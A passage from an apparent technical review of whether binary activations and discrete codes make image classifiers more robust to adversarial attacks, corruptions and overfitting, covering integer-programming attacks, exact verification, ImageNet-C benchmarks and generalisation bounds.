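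With transferred attacks at a budget of 0.125, the BNN and the smooth network fell to nearly 0% accuracy, while the 0-1 loss network kept 40%. Since the BNN and the 0-1 loss network both had sign units, binary activations alone can't explain the difference. Even 40% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Xue and colleagues also estimated the smallest change needed to fool each network, and the 0-1 loss network usually needed the largest. Those estimates cover at most five images and come from label-only searches, which are unreliable on step-like functions. A white-box attack adapted to sign units would be a better test.

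### Attacks by integer programming

Integer programming can attack a binary network without any substitute gradient. An integer program is a list of linear conditions in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, together with a quantity to maximise. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote the whole attack in this form. The unknowns are the change to each pixel, limited to ε, and the output *h* of each hidden unit, which is 0 or 1. Two conditions tie *h* to the unit's pre-activation *a*:

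$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1 - h)$$

where *U* and *L* are the largest and smallest values *a* can take. If *h* is 0, the first condition forces *a* to be zero or less. If *h* is 1, the second forces it to be zero or more. The program maximises the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the predicted class. If the solver finishes, its answer is the best possible attack within the budget.

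This is too slow for all but very small networks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Doubling the width raised the average to 777 seconds. Khalil and colleagues therefore designed a faster method, IProp, which works backwards one layer at a time. It picks a few units to flip in the last hidden layer, looks for a pattern in the previous layer that would flip them, and repeats this until it reaches the image. If the resulting change to the image improves the attack, IProp keeps it and tries to flip more units.

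The researchers ran two attacks, IProp and a many-step version of FGSM, for three minutes per image on networks with two to five layers of 100 to 500 units. IProp fooled the networks more often in nearly every setting on MNIST and FashionMNIST. FGSM mostly stopped improving after about 30 seconds, although stronger attacks existed. The problem lay in the substitute gradient, which comes from a smooth version of the network. When the researchers varied a single input of a small BNN, the smooth version's scores changed quite differently from the real network's. Large class scores can't be the reason, because this version of FGSM maximised the difference between two raw scores, with no softmax to saturate. Starting IProp from the result of a short FGSM run could still make it considerably more successful.

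The experiments show that gradient attacks can overstate how robust a binary network is, even when its scores are not saturated. They included no full-precision networks, so they can't show whether binary or full-precision networks are more robust.

### Proving that no adversarial example exists

For a given image and budget, exact verification either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. It suits binary networks because each unit's output depends only on how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights. The unit from the error-correction example, sign(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃), outputs +1 exactly when at least two of these hold: *x*₁ is +1, *x*₂ is +1, and *x*₃ is -1. Any unit with binary inputs and weights is a rule of this kind, so a whole network can be written as a logical formula. The verifier adds the conditions that every pixel stays within the budget and that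 the predicted class is wrong. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy every condition. Any solution gives an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that there is none, the network is robust for that image and budget.

Verifiers for full-precision networks have to work with real numbers, but the networks run on rounded floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have used this mismatch to construct adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. Binary networks avoid the problem when they compute with whole-number counts.

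Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to translate a deep network exactly into a Boolean formula. Their BNN had one hidden layer of 200 units and three of 100, and it first rounded each pixel to one of two values. Even so, the formulas averaged about 5 million clauses. They tested 200 correctly classified images from a version of MNIST with photographs behind the digits. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level out of 255, they proved 138 images robust and found adversarial examples for 53, with the rest undecided after five minutes. At five grey levels, they could prove only 4 robust. Even with discrete codes and rounded pixels, many images were very close to a decision boundary.

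*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) provides the best comparison with full-precision networks. Jia and Rinard built a SAT solver that handles counting constraints directly, and they trained binary networks that were easy to verify, with mostly zero weights and low thresholds. The table compares their results with published results for full-precision networks with the same architectures. All the networks were trained for robustness. "Undecided" is the share of images on which the full-precision verifier ran out of time. The verifier for binary networks finished on every image.

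| Dataset and budget | Size | Binary, unmodified | Binary, proven | Full-precision, unmodified | Full-precision, proven | Full-precision, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.4% | 89.3% | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.5% | 91.7% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.3% | 66.4% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.4% | 77.6% | 97.5% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
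| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.6% | 26.1% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 47.4% | 30.5% | 61.4% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.8% | 18.9% | 40.5% | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.0% | 22.6% | 42.8% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The full-precision network has the higher proven accuracy in six of the eight rows. In the other two, the binary network's lead is smaller than the share of undecided images. For example, the large full-precision network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 19.8% and 25.2%, and the binary network's 22.6% falls inside that range. These are the only figures in the comparison that don't depend on the strength of an attack, and they provide no evidence that binary codes make a network more robust.

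The networks also differed in their inputs and training methods. To train for robustness, Jia and Rinard could round the pixels in steps of twice the budget, which by itself removes many small changes. Some of the binary networks' proven accuracy may therefore come from this rounding. The results for the large full-precision networks cover only 1,000 test images.

Exact verification can also measure how far an attack overstates robustness. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a large BNN trained with the usual clipped straight-through estimator had 22.8% accuracy under PGD, but only 11.1% was real. Jia and Rinard replaced the clipped gradient with a smoother one:

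$$g_r = \left(1 - \tanh^2(\alpha r)\right) g_q$$

where *r* and *g_q* are the pre-activation and the incoming gradient, as in the clipped version, and α controls how quickly the gradient fades away from the threshold. Before each pass through the data, they chose the α that made PGD most successful. This raised the proven accuracy to 20.1%, with 24.7% under PGD. Adding adversarial examples that the verifier found, for images on which PGD had kept failing, raised it to 22.6%. So at least some of the disappointing results of adversarial training on BNNs come from poor substitute gradients and not from a limit on what binary networks can learn.

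All these networks are small. The larger design has four convolutional layers, with at most 64 filters each, and three fully connected layers. None of the networks in the table classified more than 62% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the binary ResNet-18s in ARBiBench classified over 90% correctly. The ranking could differ for networks the size of ResNet-18.

Verification has since become faster and more reliable. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, extended it to networks that mix binary and ordinary layers, as most BNNs do. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver that also writes proofs for a separate program to check. It produced checked proofs for 99% of the benchmark questions in which no adversarial example existed, compared with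 62% for the best earlier method. It can also estimate how many adversarial inputs an image has, which is more informative than checking whether one exists when at least one is likely to. This work limits the number of input bits an attacker may flip, so its results don't translate directly into pixel budgets such as 8/255.

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a BNN give a chosen output, so no known method is fast on every such network. The same holds when an attacker may fill a rectangle of the image with any pixel values. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, so binary networks' advantage in verification is practical and doesn't extend to the hardest cases.

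The problem becomes easy if the rectangle must be a single shade. Each first-layer pre-activation then changes linearly with the shade, so each first-layer unit can flip at most once. Later layers can change only when a first-layer unit flips. With 1,000 first-layer units, there are at most 1,001 ranges of shades for each position of the rectangle, and testing one shade from each range covers every possible shade.

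## Random noise, image corruptions and unfamiliar images

Most changes to an image come from ordinary causes such as camera noise, lens blur and fog, not from an attacker. These changes usually do much less harm than an attack of the same size, so discrete codes might help with them despite failing against attackers. There is less evidence on this than on attacks. Codebook tokens improve accuracy on corrupted and unfamiliar images, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the tokens being discrete. Binary activations have shown no clear advantage.

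### The benchmarks

ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's test images, each at five levels of severity. They cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For a corruption *c*, it compares a network's error rates *E* with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

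where *s* is the severity. The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, so lower is better and 100% matches AlexNet. It measures total errors and not the loss caused by corruption, so a network that is more accurate on unmodified images tends to get a better mCE without being any less sensitive to noise.

Other benchmarks use unfamiliar kinds of images. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of all 1,000. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Stylized-ImageNet contains the test images redrawn in the style of various paintings, which destroys texture but keeps shape. Rounding could plausibly help with noise by erasing small changes, but the difference between a sketch and a photograph is too large to erase this way, so any benefit on sketches needs a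 different explanation.

### Binary activations

*BiBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight binarisation methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. All eight use binary weights and activations, except in the first and last layers. For each corruption, the researchers divided the accuracy that full-precision networks lost by the accuracy that binary networks lost, then averaged the ratios, so a score above 100% means that the binary networks lost less. The scores ranged from 81% to 103%, with two methods above 100%. Qin and colleagues conclude that binary networks are about as robust to corruption as full-precision ones.

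The score does not account for binary networks' lower accuracy on unmodified images. The best method scored 103.3% and reached 96.7% of full-precision accuracy on those images. If a corruption cut a full-precision network's accuracy from 94% to 74%, that method's network would lose slightly less accuracy, falling from about 90.9% to 71.6%, but would still make more mistakes than the full-precision network.

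Qin and colleagues attribute the robustness to the width of the rounding intervals. A sign function has only two intervals, both unbounded, so they expect it to tolerate more noise than finer rounding. They add that natural corruption is usually weaker than adversarial noise. But a small change can flip the sign of a pre-activation near zero, however wide the intervals are. Fog or heavy noise can also change pixels by far more than 8/255. Six of the eight methods also lacked the advantage that this explanation implies.

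*Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network* (2022) is one of the few works to test binary networks on ImageNet-C. It adds a training penalty that keeps a binary layer from amplifying input changes much more or less than the underlying full-precision weights would. The penalty lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of two existing methods from 89.2% to 84.9% and from 87.5% to 84.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that binary layers amplify input changes unless training prevents it. The test used only the highest corruption severity and included no full-precision network, so it can't show whether binarisation itself helped or hurt.

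### Discretised pixels

Kishida and Nakayama (2022) tested discretised inputs in *Pixel to Binary Embedding Towards Robustness for CNNs*. Their method learns a 64-bit code for each of the 256 brightness levels. The bits are the signs of learned real numbers, and a penalty encourages neighbouring levels to have similar codes. They compared it with ordinary pixels, thermometer encoding and one-hot encoding, in which a single 1 marks the brightness band. They also trained all the networks on randomly altered images, with a penalty for inconsistent predictions.

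The table shows results for a ResNet-50. The four middle columns average the corruption errors within each group.

| Input | Error on unmodified images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 22.6% | 65.7% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| One-hot | 23.5% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| Thermometer | 22.9% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 65.5% | 67.5% | 66.2% |
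| Learned code | 23.3% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 65.6% |

All three encodings helped most with noise and digital effects and hardly at all with weather. This is roughly what we would expect if the encodings filter out scattered changes to individual pixels, because fog and snow alter whole regions. The gains were small, and each encoding slightly raised the error on unmodified images. The gains also depended on training time. On CIFAR-100-C, one of the three networks that Kishida and Nakayama tested did worse with the learned code than with ordinary pixels after 50 or 100 epochs, and better only after 200.

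### Codebook tokens beside pixel patches

The largest gains come from vector quantisation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector and combines information across patches. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave the transformer a second description of each patch. They first trained a VQGAN, a vector-quantised encoder and decoder that learns to reconstruct images without labels. Its encoder assigns each patch one of 1,024 codebook entries, so 768 pixel values become a 10-bit token. The transformer receives the entry's 256 numbers alongside 32 numbers computed directly from the pixels. The encoder stays fixed while the transformer learns to classify, but the codebook entries continue to adapt.

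The table compares four versions of a mid-sized transformer, ViT-B, all trained on ImageNet. The version in the last column uses continuous features from a convolutional network instead of the tokens. The figures are accuracies except in the last row, where lower is better.

| Test | Pixels only | Tokens only | Tokens and pixels | Continuous features and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 78.4% |
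| ImageNet-R | 38.2% | 48.8% | 44.8% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.6% | 39.1% | 34.6% | 25.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.9% | 14.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 53.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 58.4% |

Tokens and pixels together beat pixels alone on every test, including all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The gains mostly remained with training on ImageNet-21K, a dataset about 11 times as large. There, adding tokens lowered the mCE from 49.6% to 38.7%, but accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 46.6% to 45.0%.

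The results for tokens alone give less support to the idea that discrete codes absorb noise. Tokens alone gave the best scores on renditions, sketches and stylised images, but their mCE was slightly worse than with pixels alone. Adding just eight continuous numbers per patch lowered it from 55.2% to 48.4%. In other transformers, tokens alone lowered the mCE from 88.7% to 74.8% in a ViT-B trained with less varied images, but raised it from 62.0% to 66.8% in a smaller model. Mao and colleagues found that the tokens often lose small objects, which probably explains the fall on ImageNet-A, where objects tend to be small.

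They attribute the gains to tokens making the network rely on shape instead of texture. When the decoder rebuilds an image from its tokens, it usually preserves the object's outline but replaces much of the fine texture. To test this explanation, they used images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ViT-B's answers matched the shape 42% of the time without tokens and 62% with them. People choose the shape 96% of the time.

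They also removed the information about where each patch lies in the image. The ordinary ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 2 points. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 56.3% for the model that used tokens and pixels, and from 78.7% to 16.3% for the one that used tokens alone. A single token evidently carries too little information about the class, so the network has to use the arrangement of the tokens. Using arrangement isn't quite the same as recognising shape, but this result and the cat-and-elephant test together make the explanation fairly convincing. If it is right, the codes help because they discard texture, whether or not they stay fixed when the image changes slightly.

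### Discreteness or the tokeniser

The tokens come from an extra network with 23.7 million parameters, trained separately on a different task, which could have improved robustness even without rounding. The continuous features in the table are meant to rule this out, and they did no better than pixels alone at any of the six sizes tested. But Mao and colleagues say only that these features came from a network with the same architecture as the tokeniser's encoder, and don't say whether it was the same trained network. They also call the features global, which may mean that they describe the whole image and not individual patches. Mao and colleagues do not report a cleaner test, in which the transformer would receive the trained encoder's output just before rounding.

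Their other experiments suggest that the tokeniser's quality matters a great deal. In the ImageNet-21K setting, they compared tokens alone from two tokenisers of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet-21K. Accuracy on unmodified images was almost identical, at 83.3% and 83.4%, but the mCE was 55.3% with the first and 45.9% with the second. The same transformer with pixels alone had an mCE of 49.6%, so replacing pixels with discrete tokens raised or lowered the error depending on the tokeniser's training data. A tokeniser with about an eighth of the parameters also did worse on every benchmark.

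The coarseness of the code mattered much less. Shrinking the codebook from 8,192 entries to 1,024 raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by 1 point, but also raised the mCE by 0.8 points and slightly lowered accuracy on sketches. If discreteness were the main cause of the gains, coarser codes would probably have had a larger and more consistent effect.

### Codes used only to make training images

Another group got similar gains from a classifier with no discrete code in it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, used a VQGAN only to produce training images. For each image, their method does the following:

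1. It encodes the image into codebook entries and decodes them into a reconstruction.
2. It computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel of the reconstruction.
3. It adds 0.1 times this gradient to the original image.
4. It encodes and decodes the result, and trains the classifier on that.

The procedure changes about 3.8% of the codebook entries. At test time, the classifier receives ordinary pixels.

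For a ViT-B, this lowered the mCE from 54.5% to 44.7% and raised accuracy from 39.5% to 47.3% on ImageNet-R, from 19.0% to 30.2% on ImageNet-A, and from 79.9% to 81.5% on unmodified images. All four scores are better than those of the transformer that received tokens and pixels, so a network doesn't need a discrete code to become this robust to corruptions and unfamiliar images.

Passing the training images through the codebook without changing any entries lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) only from 76.7% to 76.3%. Replacing 3.8% of the entries at random lowered it to 74.7%, and choosing the changes adversarially lowered it to 74.2%. Most of this improvement therefore comes from varying the training images. A codebook may be a good source of realistic variation, but its coarseness seems to matter little here too, since a codebook of 256 entries gave almost the same mCE as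 one of 16,384.

Mao, Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the codebook at test time, so that the trained classifier saw only reconstructed images. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 55.4% under FGSM and from 14.4% to 20.4% on a ready-made set of adversarial images. The FGSM result could partly reflect gradient masking, although the improvement on the ready-made images suggests that some of the gain is real. But the mCE worsened from 74.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on ImageNet-R, -A and -Sketch fell. The ViT-B showed the same pattern. The codebook therefore reduced performance on corrupted and unfamiliar images, even though the classifier had trained on images that had passed through it. The encoder and decoder also lose detail, so rounding may not be the only cause.

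All this evidence comes from image classifiers and from tokenisers of 2021 and 2022. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested newer tokenisers in 2026, but against attacks rather than corruptions. It is still an open question whether the newer tokenisers make the models built on them more robust to blur, noise or unfamiliar images.

### How a network can resist noise and fail under attack

A network can be robust to random noise but not to adversarial attacks. In Xue and colleagues' experiments with small networks, the BNN and the smooth network lost no visible accuracy to random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.125, but they failed almost completely under transferred attacks with a budget of 0.125.

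A simple voting network shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 sign units vote between two classes, and 650 vote for the right class on a given image. Each unit has 3,072 random weights of +0.01 or -0.01, as in the linearity example, so its pre-activation typically has a magnitude of about 0.32. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 typically shifts a pre-activation by about 0.07, in a direction unrelated to the vote, so about 7% of the units flip. The right class loses 44 votes and gains 24, and still wins by 630 to 370.

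Suppose an attacker instead changes every pixel value by 0.125, for a total change of about the same L2 length. No single change works best against all 650 units that vote correctly, so the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that hurts more of them. This shifts each of those units towards its threshold by only about 0.12 on average, but about 190 of them flip. If 24 of the other units again flip to the right class by chance, the wrong class wins by 516 to 484, even though nearly four-fifths of the 1,000 units still vote as they did before the attack.

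Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to corruption either. Mao, Chen and colleagues also tested ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained. The one trained with a budget of 8/255 had an mCE of 91.6%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. Part of the difference comes from its lower accuracy on unmodified images (54.5% versus 76.1%). Adversarial training with an L2 budget of only 0.01 slightly improved the mCE, to 75.3%.

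## Whether discrete codes reduce overfitting

Overfitting lowers a network's accuracy even on new images of the same kind it trained on, whereas attacks, noise and sketches test it on different kinds of images. Rounding might reduce overfitting by adding noise during training, which stops the network from relying on exact values, much as dropout does. It might also reduce capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. Or a discrete code might have too little room to record the details of individual training images. Good evidence shows that noise helps on small datasets, but most of that evidence comes from networks with rounded weights, not discrete codes.

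### Rounding as a source of noise

The claim that binarisation regularises a network goes back to BinaryConnect, which rounds the weights but leaves the activations continuous. Courbariaux and colleagues tried a deterministic version, which uses the sign of each stored weight during and after training, and a random version. In the random version, a stored weight *w* between -1 and 1 becomes +1 with probability (*w* + 1)/2 and -1 otherwise. A weight of 0.4 becomes +1 70% of the time, so its average is still 0.4. Training draws new values for every small batch of images. After training, this version uses the stored real-valued weights, just as a network trained with dropout then uses all its units.

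Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, extended the claim to BNNs. They describe their training method as a variant of dropout that binarises weights and activations instead of setting half of the activations to zero. The table lists test error rates from both papers.

| Training method | Finished network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | Full-precision | 1.30% | 10.64% | 2.44% |
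| Dropout | Full-precision | 1.01% | – | – |
| BinaryConnect, deterministic | Binary weights | 1.29% | 9.90% | 2.30% |
| BinaryConnect, random | Full-precision | 1.18% | 8.27% | 2.15% |
| BNN, deterministic | Binary weights and activations | 0.96% (with dropout) | 11.40% | 2.80% |
| BNN, random activations | Binary weights and activations | 1.40% | 10.15% | 2.53% |

Random BinaryConnect gave the largest gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it cut the error rate from 10.64% to 8.27%, far more than chance could explain on 10,000 test images. Its finished networks contain nothing discrete, so the benefit must come from noise during training. The deterministic version cut the error rate by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST. Dropout did better than both versions on MNIST, and the paper has no dropout results for the other two datasets. It lists a published error rate of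 1.94% on SVHN for DropConnect, which sets random weights to zero during training.

Binary activations show no such clear benefit. Courbariaux and colleagues' deterministic BNN used BinaryConnect's CIFAR-10 architecture with only the activations changed. Its error rate was 11.40%, higher than with binary weights alone (9.90%) or with no rounding. Extra image preprocessing in the BinaryConnect experiments may account for part of the difference.

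The BNN with random activations did better on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 10.15%, although it also used a different optimiser. On SVHN, both BNNs did worse than the unregularised network. The 0.96% on MNIST is the lowest in its column, but that network also used dropout. Without dropout and with half as many units per layer, the error rate was 1.40%.

Dropout resembles random rounding more than it resembles the sign function. Dropout draws new noise every time the network processes an image during training, so the network can't adapt to any particular error. With fixed weights, a sign function makes the same rounding error on an image every time. That error also remains after training, when dropout is turned off.

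Rubiales and David (2026), in *Pruning Binarized Neural Networks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with binary activations and real-valued weights for 300 epochs, then binarised the weights as well and trained for another 300. Test accuracy was higher when both were binary, which they attribute to the noise from rounding the weights combined with the higher learning rate at the start of the second stage. But the second stage also doubled the training time, and they describe no control network that kept real-valued weights for all 600 epochs. The activations were binary in both stages, so binary codes can't have caused the improvement.

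### Regularisation or underfitting

Papers need to report both training and test accuracy to show whether discrete codes reduce overfitting. If binarising a network lowers its training accuracy from 99% to 85% and its test accuracy from 90% to 83%, the generalisation gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though the network is less accurate on both sets. Test accuracy alone isn't enough either, because a drop could come from underfitting or from more overfitting.

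BinaryConnect reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10, where it had higher training error but better accuracy on new images. BNNs, however, underfit ImageNet, with low accuracy on both training and held-out images. Hubara and colleagues couldn't bring the training error down to zero, and it stayed fairly close to the held-out error. Accuracy fell from 56.6% at full precision to 41.8% for AlexNet, and from 71.6% to 47.1% for GoogLeNet, another convolutional network.

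One-bit activations caused much of this loss. When Hubara and colleagues kept AlexNet's weights binary but used two bits per activation instead of one, accuracy rose to 51.0%, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy.

Better training methods have narrowed the accuracy gap between binary and full-precision networks. *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison on ImageNet in which the full-precision network scored 78.9%, while the best binarisation method scored 72.3% with binary weights alone and 68.0% with binary weights and activations. On CIFAR-10, binarising both lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.2%. Recent progress on ImageNet has been slow. *SURGE* (2026), a method for training binary networks, improved on an earlier method by 0.6 points in one training set-up and 0.2 in another. *Task-Oriented Communication with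 Hybrid-Precision Models* (2026) describes the gap to full precision as persistent.

Limited capacity may not be the only reason a BNN fits its training images badly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *BD-Net* that extreme quantisation also makes training unstable. The substitute gradient may fail to find good weights even if they exist.

Lower capacity does not prevent memorisation either. The CIFAR-10 architecture that Courbariaux and colleagues used has about 14 million weights, so its binary version stores about 14 million bits. Recording the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes takes only about 166,000 bits, so the network has more than 80 times as many bits as it would need. Rubiales and David removed 45% of this network's weights, and its test accuracy stayed at 89.7%. Göring and colleagues' networks with scattered sign codes reached high training accuracy, which showed that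 the activations also have room to memorise.

Binary networks can still gain a lot from ordinary remedies for overfitting. In Rubiales and David's experiments, the same architecture scored 80.5% without data augmentation and 89.7% when training also used randomly flipped and cropped images. The benefit probably depends on the rest of the training procedure, since Courbariaux and colleagues had reached 88.6% without augmentation.

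### A bound for finite codes

If a classifier receives only a code with few possible values, we can prove a limit on how much it can overfit. Suppose an encoder turns each image into one of *M* codes, and a classifier assigns each code to one of *C* classes. Each classifier is a table with one class per code, so there are only *C*^*M* possible classifiers.

Suppose also that the encoder is fixed before anyone draws the *n* training images. For a single classifier chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly low training error. The chance that the training error is more than *t* below the true error is at most exp(-2*nt*²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the *C*^*M* classifiers is at most *C*^*M* times as large. Setting this product equal to a small probability δ and solving for *t* gives

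$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{M \ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 - δ, this holds for every classifier at once, including the one that training produces. The table shows the limit for 50,000 images, ten classes and δ = 0.05.

| Possible codes | Binary units needed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.077 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 0.31 |
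| 65,536 | 16 | 1.23 |

With 256 codes, test accuracy can be at most about 8 points below training accuracy. With 65,536 codes, the limit is above 100 points, which is useless because no gap can be that large. Each extra binary unit doubles the number of codes, so the bound is informative only for very narrow layers. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good accuracy, because a classifier with too few codes can be equally bad on training images and new ones.

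The assumption of a fixed encoder matters even more, because the encoder normally trains on the same images as the classifier and can memorise them. An encoder that did this could give each training image the code for its correct class and give new images random codes. Accuracy would then be 100% on the training images and 10% on new ones, a gap of 0.90, but the formula for ten codes gives 0.016.

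A ready-made image tokeniser would satisfy the assumption if it was trained on other images. But a 128-token sequence from the tokeniser TiTok can take 2^1,664 different values, which is too many for the bound to be useful.

### Discrete messages inside a network

Liu and colleagues proved related bounds in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*. They cut each message between parts of a network into *G* segments and replace each segment with one of *L* codebook entries, so there are *L*^*G* possible messages. For a quantity that is never larger than 1 in absolute value, their main bound is

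$$\sqrt{\frac{G \ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of codes, whereas the bound above grows with the square root of that number. With 15 segments, 30 entries, 50,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, the limit is only 0.023, even though there are about 10^22 possible codes. It can be this small because it covers each code's contribution separately. The overall gap is the sum of all these contributions, and adding up 10^22 limits of 0.023 gives a bound far too large to be useful.

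In an appendix, Liu and colleagues bound the whole gap and let the encoder and codebook depend on the training data. In this bound, *L*^*G* itself appears under the square root, together with a term that grows with the number of encoder parameters. For an encoder with a million parameters trained on 50,000 examples, that term alone makes a simplified version of the bound exceed 6. The matching bound without a codebook contains the same term, so the theory doesn't imply that a codebook keeps the encoder from overfitting.

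The experiments are more encouraging. In a test about simple shapes, a transformer with discrete messages in eight segments scored 88.0% on questions about two objects, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary version. On questions about three objects, the scores were 62.7% and 57.3%. With a single segment, the gains were smaller and varied a lot between runs. The results table doesn't include training accuracies, so it's unclear whether the discrete messages reduced overfitting or helped the model learn the task.

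Most of the other tests used conditions that differed from training, such as fewer objects or a different starting frame in video games. Discrete messages improved the average score in all eight games, with p-values below 0.05 in five of them. This is evidence of better generalisation to data unlike the training data, which the usual generalisation gap does not measure.

The results also depended on what the network rounded. In one task, rounding the messages worked much better than rounding a module's inputs or internal state. In the graph networks, which connect objects in a scene, rounding the information that goes into a message worked significantly worse than rounding the finished message. If rounding were a general-purpose regulariser, the location should matter less.

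A follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022), gave more mixed results. A larger code makes it easier to fit the training data but loosens the bound on the generalisation gap, so Liu, Lamb and colleagues let the network choose a code size for each input and penalise large codes.

They tested this on seven games and a task with moving shapes. A fixed-size codebook beat continuous messages on five of the eight tasks and lost on three, including two games, BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man, where discrete messages had helped in the earlier paper. The best adaptive version beat continuous messages on seven tasks, but on Ms. Pac-Man it scored 0.057, compared with 0.152. On some tasks, performance improved when the network could also choose not to round.

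### Small codebooks and compressed codes

Codebook size can also act as a regulariser in autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. *Learning Product Codebooks Using Vector-Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* (Wu and Flierl, 2018) points out that a codebook with *K* entries limits each code to log₂ *K* bits. A small codebook forces similar images to share codes or get neighbouring ones, while a large one lets the encoder give them very different codes, which makes reconstruction easier but tends to cause overfitting.

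Wu and Flierl have little direct evidence for this. On MNIST, a codebook of 25 entries gave lower reconstruction error than a smaller one, but plots of the codes showed more overlap between digits. They take this overlap as a sign of poor generalisation, but do not compare errors on training and new images. They reduced the problem without shrinking the codebook by giving less weight to the training terms that pull codebook entries and encoder outputs together. This leaves larger rounding errors, which they compare to adding noise, so here too noise may explain part of the benefit.

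If bottlenecks prevent overfitting, networks whose codes carry less information should classify new images better. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) tested this on 375 networks with real-valued weights and binary activations in their fully connected hidden layers. The information in such a code can be measured as its entropy in bits, which depends on how often each pattern of ones and zeros occurs. A layer of ten binary units can carry at most 10 bits, and identifying one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits.

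Researchers can estimate this reliably only for small layers, up to about ten units with 10,000 test images. In wider layers, nearly every image can have its own pattern, so the estimate levels off at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the true value is. Nothnagel and Geiger note that some earlier studies used layers too wide for reliable estimates.

In most of their networks, the information in the code ended at least a quarter below its peak. In one MNIST network it fell to just over 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had come to use roughly one pattern per class. That network classified 96.8% of test images correctly.

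But networks with more compressed codes were not consistently more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and compared the networks within 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. Networks with more compressed codes were significantly less accurate in 12 combinations and significantly more accurate in 4, and the other 3 showed no significant relationship. In 2 of the 12, the layers were too wide for the estimates to be fully reliable.

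A code that loses information may be dropping irrelevant details or details the classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy in one small network first rose and then fell as weight decay got stronger, which Nothnagel and Geiger interpret as a shift from overfitting to underfitting. The study didn't measure the generalisation gap and covered only small networks, so wider layers could behave differently. Compressed codes can also be continuous, and one continuous method, latent point collapse, slightly raised test accuracy.

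### Whether less overfitting would help against attacks

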